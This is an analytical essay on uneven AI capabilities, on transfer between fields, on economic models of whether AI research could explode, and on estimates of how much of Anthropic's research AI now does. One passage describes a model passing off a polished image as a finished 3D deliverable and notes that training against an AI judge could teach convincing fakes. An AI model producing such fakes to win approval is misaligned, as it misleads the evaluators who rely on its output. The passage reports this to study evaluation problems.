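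In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls the current situation "Jagged AGI". He thinks Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still falls well behind people in important parts of many of those tasks.

### One general ability or several

A model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. Researchers study this with factor analysis, which estimates how few underlying abilities could account for many models' scores on many tests. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found that a single factor explained 85% of the differences in scores among 1,232 models from a public leaderboard. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks required three factors: reasoning, comprehension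 and basic language modelling.

These results are weaker evidence of transfer between fields than they appear. Large models have usually been trained with more computing power and more text of every kind than small ones, so they do better on nearly every test. Rich cities similarly tend to have both better hospitals and better airports, though building an airport doesn't improve the hospitals. A strong general factor can therefore arise even if training a model in one field doesn't improve its performance in any other. Both studies also used the short language tests of 2023 and earlier, which are much more alike than programming and nursing are.

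A more recent comparison found a weaker connection between two tasks that look almost the same. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) asked models open questions, some general and some scientific, and had them keep producing ideas until the ideas became repetitive or incoherent. Across models, the general and scientific scores had a correlation of 0.76, so one accounted for about 58% of the variation in the other. OpenAI's models improved strongly on general questions but levelled off on scientific ones, where Anthropic's did relatively well.

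Mathur and colleagues also found that stronger models varied more from question to question. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that averages three ideas has less room to fall below its average than one that averages 30. The study also used older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Newer models still have very different strengths and weaknesses. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at the top of Epoch AI's test of office work. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that when Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot, GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and Fable 5.1 came last with 29.1. If one general ability determined nearly everything, two models that tied on office work would have scored closer together on the robot test.

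### Experiments on transfer

To find out whether skill carries over, researchers have to train a model in one field and test it in another. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) did this for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, by comparing models trained on ordinary text alone with models trained on text mixed with computer code. Adding code made the models up to 12 times as good at writing code. The gains outside programming were much smaller, at up to 8.2% in ordinary-language reasoning and up to 4.2% in general knowledge, relative to text alone.

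Later training in one field can weaken a model in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that developers had trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. To find out why, the researchers trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics problems. Versions rewarded for correct answers also improved in other fields, while versions trained to imitate written solutions often lost some of their general ability.

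This supports the expectation that gains will spread, because leading laboratories now rely heavily on reward-based training. But transfer also seems to depend on what was in a model's pre-training text. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled about 92,000 problems in six fields for *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Training on other fields readily improved results in mathematics, programming and science, which are all common in pre-training text. It helped much less with logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and questions about tables, where models needed practice on the same kind of problem.

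So practice in one field may mostly help a model use knowledge it already has in another. That would make transfer strong among subjects with large written records and weak for work that leaves few records. But all these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may transfer more.

Laboratories rarely publish what they train on, so outsiders have to take their word for the strongest recent claims. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 became substantially better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained on. This could be transfer from other fields, which would be impressive, or transfer from one robot task to another, and the claim doesn't distinguish the two.

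The humanoid test suggests that skill in programming helps with planning a robot's route but not with handling objects. The models controlled the robot by writing code, after five practice runs on each task, and a separate program kept it balanced. All nine models earned full marks for walking around packages in a warehouse. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. They had great trouble closing the robot's fingers around an object.

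A separate experiment by Robocurve with real robot arms suggests another way for gains to spread. OpenAI's Astra model stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build tools that let Astra send several commands at once and adjust the arms' speed. Using these tools, the same model succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median time of four minutes. An AI that is very good at programming can therefore improve AI performance in another field by building better tools, without any new knowledge of that field. This helps most where clumsy tools are the main obstacle, which was partly the case in computer use.

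### Practice on the test

Rising scores in several fields may also come from training separately for each one. This concern is clearest for METR's own software tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of them took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. The task descriptions are public, and most of the tasks in that range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. OpenAI has said that it trains its coding models for such work.

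Laboratories have good commercial reasons to train for these skills, so the essay doesn't accuse anyone of cheating. A METR employee replied that the exponential trend holds even when one fits other curves to the data. That answers a doubt about the mathematics, but it can't show that skill in these tasks carries over to work that laboratories have not targeted. The results fit Lambert's view that AI systems become proficient in fields when laboratories target them.

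Hong and colleagues give the same problem as one reason economic effects lag behind benchmark scores. They compare it to teaching a student for the SAT, the American university entrance test. The student learns some mathematics, but their score rises more than their knowledge.

### The argument that AI needs real problems

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives the most direct argument that an explosion in AI research would stay narrow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed accepts that AI may soon do all AI research, but denies that a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers, cut off from the economy, could then produce systems that are superhuman at everything.

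His first premise is that AI systems get good at what they practise. He cites an account from Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises, in which an engineer spends a week on an exercise that corrects one weakness observed in a model. He thinks laboratories would not need to buy so many exercises if skill carried over easily.

Reed's second premise is that the material for practising most work doesn't exist. The internet contains an enormous amount of finished code, which is the actual work of programming, but only descriptions of most other jobs and advice about them. A model trained on every article about negotiation has still never made an offer and had the other side walk away. Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and suggests that most occupations are in that position today.

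One objection is that better AI researchers would find ways for AI to learn from fewer examples. A person can become a competent negotiator after a few dozen negotiations, so an AI might too. Reed answers that even a thousandfold improvement does not help if there are no relevant examples. This is true of a system that never leaves the data centre, but a system that learned as quickly as a person would need only a short time outside it to get enough examples.

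AI researchers could also build simulations. Reed objects that they couldn't tell whether success in the simulation was success at the job. The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem when it built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge to agree with people about earlier models, whose work people accepted 3.3% of the time. Then it tried the judge on two newer models:

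| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch. A laboratory that trained a model to please this judge could easily have taught it to make more convincing fakes.

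The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it might help researchers choose the better of two designs, at least until they began training against it. Simulations also have a good record where people know the rules exactly. For example, programs became superhuman at chess and Go by playing against themselves. Simulation is harder when success depends on what other people want. Reed argues that a simulation can't supply customers' reactions to a new product, because even the customers don't know how they'll react until they see it.

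He considers a third reply, that AI researchers could invent a system that keeps learning after deployment and masters each new job within hours. He doubts they could recognise a good learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is his weakest answer, because researchers already have thousands of games, programs, scientific datasets and historical records. A method that learned all of those quickly would probably do well on many other problems, though nobody knows how far it would carry over to work such as managing a hospital.

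Results since Reed published his essay in May 2026 count somewhat against him. The best published score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 4.2% to 41.3% in the next six months. The index covers trades such as animation and architecture, which leave much less of a written record than programming does. But Anthropic may have trained on thousands of similar projects, or learned from customers who used its models for them. The rise shows that AI can improve fast in such fields, but not whether the gains carried over from other fields or came from practice on similar work.

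Reed's argument also depends on how long real-world feedback takes. If a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI in customer service, the copies can gather decades of experience in a day and share it, because each conversation ends within minutes. They can't learn in a day whether a drug prevents dementia or whether a new manager has improved a factory. Even if Reed is right that practice must come from the real world, an explosion in AI research could reach fields with quick feedback almost at once but take years to reach the rest.

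## Whether an explosion in AI research needs coverage as well as performance

AI researchers choose questions, write code, compete for chips to run it on, and decide whether the results mean anything. If AI does some of these jobs very well and others not at all, progress may depend on how quickly people can do the rest.

Many models of an explosion avoid this problem by assuming that AI can already do all of the research. They also treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out the odd consequence that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In October 2026 he proposed a model that makes neither assumption.

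### Many tasks and a fixed stock of chips

Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. People can do every task, and AI can do a share that grows as it improves. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed.

He measures AI's performance by its output per unit of computing on the tasks it can do, and counts better work as more output.

The total amount of research, $E$, is

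$$E=\left(\int_0^1 x(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $x(i)$ is the amount of work that people and AI put into task $i$, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The integral adds up all the tasks. Because $\sigma$ is below 1, the tasks that get the least work hold back the total most.

The level of AI technology, $A$, then grows by much the same formula that Chan and colleagues used:

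$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

As before, $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra research speeds up progress. The constant $\delta$ only fixes the units. Better technology feeds back into research in two ways:

$$1-\alpha=A^{-\mu},\qquad \nu=cA^{\eta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is coverage, so $1-\alpha$ is the share of tasks that only people can do. $\nu$ is AI's output per unit of computing, and $c$ is another constant. A larger $\mu$ makes coverage widen faster as technology improves, and a larger $\eta$ makes performance rise faster.

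Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 9,000. With $\sigma$ at 0.61, Tadepalli's main value, and the best possible division of labour, the laboratory gets as much done as this many researchers could without AI:

| Situation | Equivalent number of researchers |
|---|---|
| AI can do half of the tasks | 4,200 |
| AI can do the same half with ten times the performance | 5,400 |
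| AI can do 90% of the tasks with the original performance | 10,000 |
| AI can do 90% of the tasks with ten times the performance | 64,000 |

Higher performance adds little while AI can do only half of the tasks. Even infinite performance would raise the total to at most about 5,900, because 1,000 people would still have to do the other half.

Wider coverage helps more in this example, because the 1,000 people can concentrate on a tenth of the tasks. But the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. At 90% coverage, every task gets the same amount of work, and extending coverage further adds nothing. The 1,000 people and AI labour equivalent to 9,000 more can do the work of at most 10,000 people.

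In general, research can't exceed either of these limits:

$$E\le\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}},\qquad E\le L+X$$

$L$ is the number of human researchers, and $X$ is the amount of AI labour, which equals $\nu$ times the stock of chips. Rising coverage raises the limit set by human-only tasks, and rising performance raises the limit set by total labour.

An explosion requires both limits to rise faster than ideas get harder to find. If human-only tasks hold research back, $E$ eventually grows in proportion to $A^{\mu/(1-\sigma)}$. If AI labour is the constraint, $E$ grows in proportion to $A^{\eta}$. Putting each of these into the formula for $dA/dt$ gives the two conditions:

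$$\lambda\mu>(1-\sigma)\beta\quad\text{(coverage)},\qquad \lambda\eta>\beta\quad\text{(performance)}$$

If either fails, growth eventually slows. Coverage never quite reaches 100% in this model, so an explosion can happen while people still do some tasks, but only if the share left to them shrinks fast enough.

### What recent trends imply

Nobody can measure $\mu$ or $\eta$ directly, because the level of AI technology has no natural unit. Tadepalli instead estimates two returns that work like $r$ under full automation. They count how many times each limit doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once, and both have to exceed 1:

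$$\text{performance returns}=\frac{g_\nu}{g_E},\qquad \text{coverage returns}=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_E}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Main value |
|---|---|---|
| $g_\nu$ | Growth of AI output per unit of computing | 0.92 a year |
| $g_E$ | Growth of research effort, measured by staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 a year |
| $g_h$ | Growth of METR's 50% time horizon since 2023 | 1.93 a year |
| $s$ | Share of that horizon growth due to better software | 0.46 |
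| $k$ | How quickly the amount of work falls off among longer tasks | 1.31 |
| $\sigma$ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 |

The growth rates are continuous, so 0.92 means that output per unit of computing grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers grow about 2.4-fold and the time horizon about 6.9-fold. Only the software share of horizon growth counts, because the chips stay fixed. With these values, performance returns are

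$$\frac{0.92}{0.86}=1.07$$

and coverage returns are

$$\frac{1.31\times0.46\times1.93}{0.39\times0.86}\approx3.5.$$

Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as productive, and an explosion requires a factor slightly above 2. The margin is much wider for coverage. An explosion requires the share of tasks that only people can do to shrink by about 24% with each doubling of effort, and on these figures it shrinks by about 61%.

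Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges based on the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them, the coverage condition alone in 37%, the performance condition alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span weak and partly outdated data. Performance had the lower returns in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle.

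The result depends most on how fast performance is growing. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. Tadepalli's rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware. That estimate is 1.17 a year, which would put performance returns at about 1.4.

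Two estimates based on the computing needed for training are 0.99 and 0.92. The fourth is only 0.09, because it excludes improvements that help more as training runs get larger. That estimate would put performance returns at about 0.1, far too low for an explosion, but it is probably too pessimistic. An improvement that helps large models most is still useful at today's scale, though such gains could fade once the number of chips stopped increasing.

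The coverage figure is also weakly supported. Tadepalli estimated $k$ from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. When he included all tasks over one hour, $k$ fell to 0.52, which would lower coverage returns to about 1.4.

### Tasks that AI can do some of the time

Tadepalli converts time horizons into coverage by assuming that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. The nearly flat curve in the MIT survey is strong evidence against this assumption for written office work, where a model with twice the horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed at any given task.

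Tadepalli doesn't calculate how much a gradual curve would change his result, but his formula can be adapted to find out. Count a task that AI completes 70% of the time as 70% covered. In the long run, the uncovered share then shrinks no faster than the odds of failure fall. For all the slopes discussed earlier, this is slower than a sharp cut-off implies. The size of the slope divided by 2.3 takes the place of $k$:

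| Success curve | Value used for $k$ | Coverage returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-off | 1.31 | 3.5 |
| METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (slope -2.3) | 1.00 | 2.6 |
| METR, models combined (slope -1.08) | 0.47 | 1.2 |
| MIT survey (slope -0.27) | 0.12 | 0.5 |

The last row uses the faster horizon growth from the MIT survey itself. Even so, coverage returns fall well below 1, and coverage replaces performance as the main obstacle.

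AI research probably resembles METR's tasks more than the MIT scenarios, and the slope for a single METR model is more relevant than the combined slope. The coverage condition may therefore still hold for programming and well-defined experiments. It is less certain to hold for writing a research plan or interpreting a confusing result, where a task's length may be a poor guide to its difficulty.

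Tadepalli could reply that coverage should mean reliable success, say 90% of the time. In METR's data, horizons for different success rates grow equally fast, so his formula would still work once the 90% horizon was long enough. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope, the 90% horizon is about a ninth of the 50% horizon. With the MIT slope, the 90% horizon is more than 100 million times shorter than the 50% horizon, so AI would cover almost no research at that standard for years.

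Another problem is that Tadepalli treats outstanding work within a task as equivalent to adequate work done more cheaply. This is reasonable for cleaning data but not for choosing a research direction, where a thousand mediocre suggestions may be worth less than one good one. He rejects this kind of substitution for research as a whole but accepts it more readily for single tasks.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) raises a similar objection to models of fully automated research. He calls the growth they describe a "labour explosion", because the supply of AI workers grows while their intelligence does not. He thinks such models give something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Tadepalli's performance data have a similar gap, because they track the cost of reaching a fixed score and don't capture improvements beyond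 it. He acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by AI with much better research judgement than any person.

### Weak links in the economy

Tadepalli adapted his model from one that the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published in 2019. In their model of economic growth, machines gradually take over tasks from people. The remaining tasks may limit growth, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

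Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since compared this kind of model with American economic history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They describe tasks as "weak links". Even if every task but one had infinite output, total output would be no greater than that of the remaining task.

They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while people continued to do the others as before. If the automated tasks account for a share $s$ of present costs, output grows by the factor

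$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2% if $\sigma$ is 0.5. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, or about a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18% with $\sigma$ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. It would rise by 50% with $\sigma$ at 0.5 and more than triple with $\sigma$ at 0.75.

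These gains are small partly because Jones and Tonetti assume that people and equipment no longer needed for their old tasks don't move to others. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and work equally well there, the 18% gain would become about 78%. Tadepalli allows such movement within a laboratory, where it is easier than in a whole economy, though a good programmer may still be a poor judge of research ideas.

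The best evidence in this literature that coverage matters is historical. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. By this estimate, most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more tasks.

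Jones and Tonetti estimated the pace of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace was half as fast, the smallest gap between machine and human productivity growth that fits their data drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. In the computer industry, freezing automation in 1987 would have reduced productivity growth by at least 20%, a much smaller share. Computing is closer to AI research than the economy as a whole is, so the 87% figure may overstate how much AI research depends on new coverage.

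They also simulate future growth. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes mathematically infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. If 5% of tasks always need people and $\sigma$ is 0.3, infinite productivity at the other 95% raises output only about 3.6-fold.

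In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) draws a similar conclusion about research. He argues that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He expects large gains only after machines take over the vast majority of such tasks.

In Benjamin Jones's model, a 1% improvement in the machines speeds up research by 1% times their current share of research spending. In his example from earlier, machines do half the tasks for a third of the budget, so a 1% improvement makes research about 0.33% faster.

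If those machines became 100 times as productive, their work would get so cheap that their share of spending would fall to about 5%, and another 1% improvement would speed up research by only 0.05%. If machines that good could do 90% of the tasks, their share would recover to about 31%. A laboratory that keeps improving its coding assistant will therefore gain less and less until AI can also do other parts of the work.

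These economic models mostly support Tadepalli's claim that performance alone is not enough, but they are weaker evidence about how low $\sigma$ is in AI research. Nobody has estimated the value he needs, so he borrowed 0.61 from GATE. With 0.3 instead, his coverage returns would fall from 3.5 to 1.9, which is still enough for an explosion. If he also used the lower value of $k$, they would fall to about 0.8, which is too low for one.

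### Computing for experiments

The chips in Tadepalli's model only run AI researchers. A real laboratory also needs chips to test the researchers' ideas, and ten times as many researchers may get little more done if they have to wait for the same machines. Tadepalli says his model can't determine whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent an explosion.

His calibration counts only staff as research effort. With Ho and Whitfill's measure, which also includes computing, effort grows by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. Performance returns then fall from 1.07 to 0.8, below the threshold of 1, while coverage returns stay well above it at about 2.6. The estimate of 1.07 is therefore too close to 1 to rely on, although this doesn't prove that an explosion is impossible.

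The economists Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether researchers and computing can replace each other. According to Tadepalli, they got two very different elasticities of substitution from the same companies. When they counted all computing used for research, the elasticity was 2.58, so more researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips. When they counted only experiments close in size to the largest training runs, it was -0.10, indistinguishable from zero, in which case more researchers would not help without more experiments.

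The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a method that works in a tiny model also works in a huge one, a laboratory can test thousands of ideas on its existing chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and that automated researchers might find better ways to do this. But researchers may learn little from small experiments about methods that help only very large models, or that fail at that scale.

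Eth and Davidson reply that progress in algorithms has also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If a new method halves the computing an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. This is a good reply when researchers want to reach a given level of ability with as little computing as possible. It is less convincing when they need to know how a method behaves in a training run that uses most of the laboratory's chips, because such a test takes up those chips however efficient the method is.

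The stock of chips would be fixed during a software explosion, so the largest training runs would stop growing. A laboratory could therefore keep running as many large experiments as it does today. But if the elasticity is close to zero, a constant supply of experiments would still prevent a growing AI workforce from speeding up progress.

### Having ideas and carrying them out

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected that having ideas would be harder for AI. Eleven mentioned computing as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

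Two of the researchers thought the hard part was judging ideas, since AI can easily produce many of them. One doctoral student described research ideas as having a "long tail", in which most are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Models tend to learn what is typical in their data, so they may be worst at recognising the exceptions. Even people with decades of experience struggle to recognise them.

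Others expected the difference to matter less. One researcher at a leading company thought a model that was very good at coding would need only a little more work to become good at AI research. A professor described much of the work as an enormous search through possible settings, which an AI with enough computing power could do. Seventeen of the 25 expected AI to progress from coding assistance to more independent research, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

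The interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, but the numbers are weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part. The answers also predate the agents of 2026. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can now sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work, so judgement may not remain a purely human task for long.

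Nathan Lambert thinks it will remain difficult. In his March 2026 *Interconnects* essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he uses the title phrase to mean a loop weakened by friction and gives three reasons to expect one.

His first reason is coverage, since good researchers have to improve many qualities of a model at once. An AI agent can repeatedly change a training program to reduce one measure of error, as in a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but doing better on that measure doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. Lambert, an experienced practitioner, estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in achieving it without making the model worse at other things.

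Lambert also recalls that automatic methods for choosing a model's design and settings were hyped during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. This is weak evidence about current agents because they can write new programs and read the results, whereas the older methods searched through options that people had listed in advance.

His second reason is that large numbers of agents get in each other's way. A researcher may get a lot done with three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40, let alone 300 or 400. This limit would disappear if AI learned to divide up a project and assign the work. But copies of the same model would still tend to have similar ideas, and many would repeat each other's work.

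This problem could make Tadepalli's estimates of returns too high. They come from years when laboratories grew by hiring people with different training and experience. A laboratory that adds a million copies of one model may get far more duplication, which would lower $\lambda$ and make both conditions harder to meet.

Lambert's third reason is that people will continue to decide how to spend billions of dollars' worth of computing. He thinks this will slow progress only slightly. Still, it shows that a company might keep people on a task AI could do because it wants a person to be responsible for the decision.

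Lambert expects AI to automate engineering and then basic model research, which is substantial coverage, but he doubts that it will find the next major change of method. If he's right, AI could greatly speed up progress within the current approach, but people would again have to come up with the idea needed to go further.

### Outrunning the bottlenecks

People who expect an explosion can accept that bottleneck tasks exist and argue that AI will take over new tasks so fast that none holds up research for long. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, who found that sufficiently fast automation of research could in principle produce an explosion despite such tasks. Their analysis allows AI to improve hardware as well as software, so it only indirectly supports an explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

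Tadepalli's model makes the argument more precise for software. The harder it is to replace one task with another, the faster AI has to take over the tasks people still do. If $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.61, the share of tasks only people can do has to shrink by about 24% each time research effort doubles. If $\sigma$ is 0.3, it has to shrink by about 38%, and if tasks can't replace each other at all, by half.

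His estimate of 61% would be enough in all three cases, but it assumes that AI will keep taking over the same fraction of the remaining work each time its time horizon doubles. The last tasks could be much harder, particularly if they require judgement that AI can't learn by practising longer programming tasks.

Even a permanent bottleneck might not limit progress for some time. If people always had to do the last 1% of tasks, unlimited AI labour could still multiply a laboratory's research by about 130,000 if $\sigma$ is 0.61, or by about 720 if it is 0.3. A shortage of computing for experiments could stop progress much earlier. Without such a shortage, the remaining human work would rule out an endless explosion but still allow a very large burst of progress.

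Some tasks also take time no matter how well AI can do them. In models such as Tadepalli's, technology reaches infinity in finite time whenever the conditions for an explosion are met. Ord shows that this can't happen if each round of the loop, from one AI system to an improved successor, takes at least a fixed amount of time, however large the improvements are.

Suppose each round takes a month, because training can't be done any faster, and successive rounds multiply a system's ability by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. After six months the system would be about two million times as able as when it started. That is much faster than exponential growth, but it never reaches infinity. For the loop to keep speeding up as the simpler models predict, AI may have to cover every slow step and find ways to shorten it.

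In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying the strengths of its links. Suppose 1% better algorithms make models 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capable models speed up the search for better algorithms by 1.2%. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If better algorithms also directly help researchers find the next ones, with a strength of 0.3, the total is 0.9. The total must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

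In this invented example, AI that could do more of the research might raise the 1.2 to 1.5, which would bring the total to 1.05. A shortage of experiments or human judgement could just as easily lower it. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising a test of AI research, from the broad abilities needed for most economically valuable work. A loop could accelerate the narrow abilities while the broad ones improved slowly. If AI became good only at certain kinds of optimisation, the loop might run out of improvements that the AI could find.

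Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the loop's present strength using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The speed-ups that AI engineers have reported since coding agents appeared imply a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both figures are very uncertain, but they see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

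## How much AI research is automated so far

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish figures on how much of their research AI does and how much faster the work goes. Nearly all of them come from the companies' own records. According to these figures, the share of research done by AI rose very sharply during 2025 and 2026, while the overall pace of progress increased much less.

### The work that Claude leads

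The most direct measure of coverage is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026. It uses an Epoch AI scale that Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where, without human involvement, an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

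Most of Anthropic's research is now at AL3 or AL4, two levels near the top of the automation scale. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Raj's *AI is now building AI* adds that more than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher by August and none had reached AL5.

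Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, according to its September post on the pace of AI development, so Claude models were grading Claude's work. A model that always gave AI too much credit would make both figures too high, but that alone wouldn't explain such a steep rise. The line between AL3 and AL4 is a more likely source of exaggeration. If Claude needed slightly less direction on many kinds of task, a lot of work could cross that line within months, even if researchers' working days had changed only a little.

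### Eight times as much code

Chan and colleagues report that Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's software rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. This share is a poor measure of coverage, because programming is only one part of research and Claude can add code without taking over anyone's work.

According to Kwa (2026), Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times as much as people used to write. Claude's true share is somewhat higher, but people at Anthropic may still be writing about as much code as before.

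Kwa, who works at METR, tried to calculate how the extra code affected researchers' output. Assuming that code is still as good and as concise as it was before 2025, he found that every economic model he used implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled that output.

For example, suppose coding and other work are equally important, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. If the other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. If coding has a weight of a third instead of a half, the factor is $8^{1/3}$, which is 2.

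Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him. His assumption is doubtful because AI may write longer code than a person would, and people may ask it for scripts and charts they would never have bothered to make themselves.

### A fifty-fold speed-up on one task

Anthropic has each new model try to make a fixed piece of training code run faster. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it about four times as fast.

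This is a large gain on a task that Claude could already do. It doesn't mean Anthropic's real training became 17 times as efficient in a year, which would far exceed the three- to sixfold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues cite for algorithms in general. If one person can make a program four times as fast in a day, the program must have contained a lot of waste. Engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code that trains leading models. The exercise also has a single goal, and running the code shows whether a change helped.

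The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what employees had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers these informal Slack polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

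More careful surveys still have problems. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and lack of detail in its questions. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer was a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in value. For example, someone who makes five charts in the time one used to take is five times as fast, but the four extra charts may not have been worth making.

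### Why wider coverage may barely change the pace

Suppose the work that Claude leads takes a tenth of the time it would take a person, and people work 1.5 times as fast where Claude collaborates. They do the last 10% of the work without help. These speeds are invented, but the second row below roughly matches Anthropic's shares for August 2026:

| Claude leads | Claude collaborates | People work alone | Overall speed-up |
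|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 10% | 1.4 times |
| 26% | 64% | 10% | 1.8 times |
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 5.3 times |

When the share of the work that Claude leads rises from 1% to 26%, the work as a whole goes only about a quarter faster. Even if Claude did that 26% instantly, the overall speed-up would be 1.9. The same increase in share speeds up the work much more later, when little work remains outside Claude's share.

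As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review of it became the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

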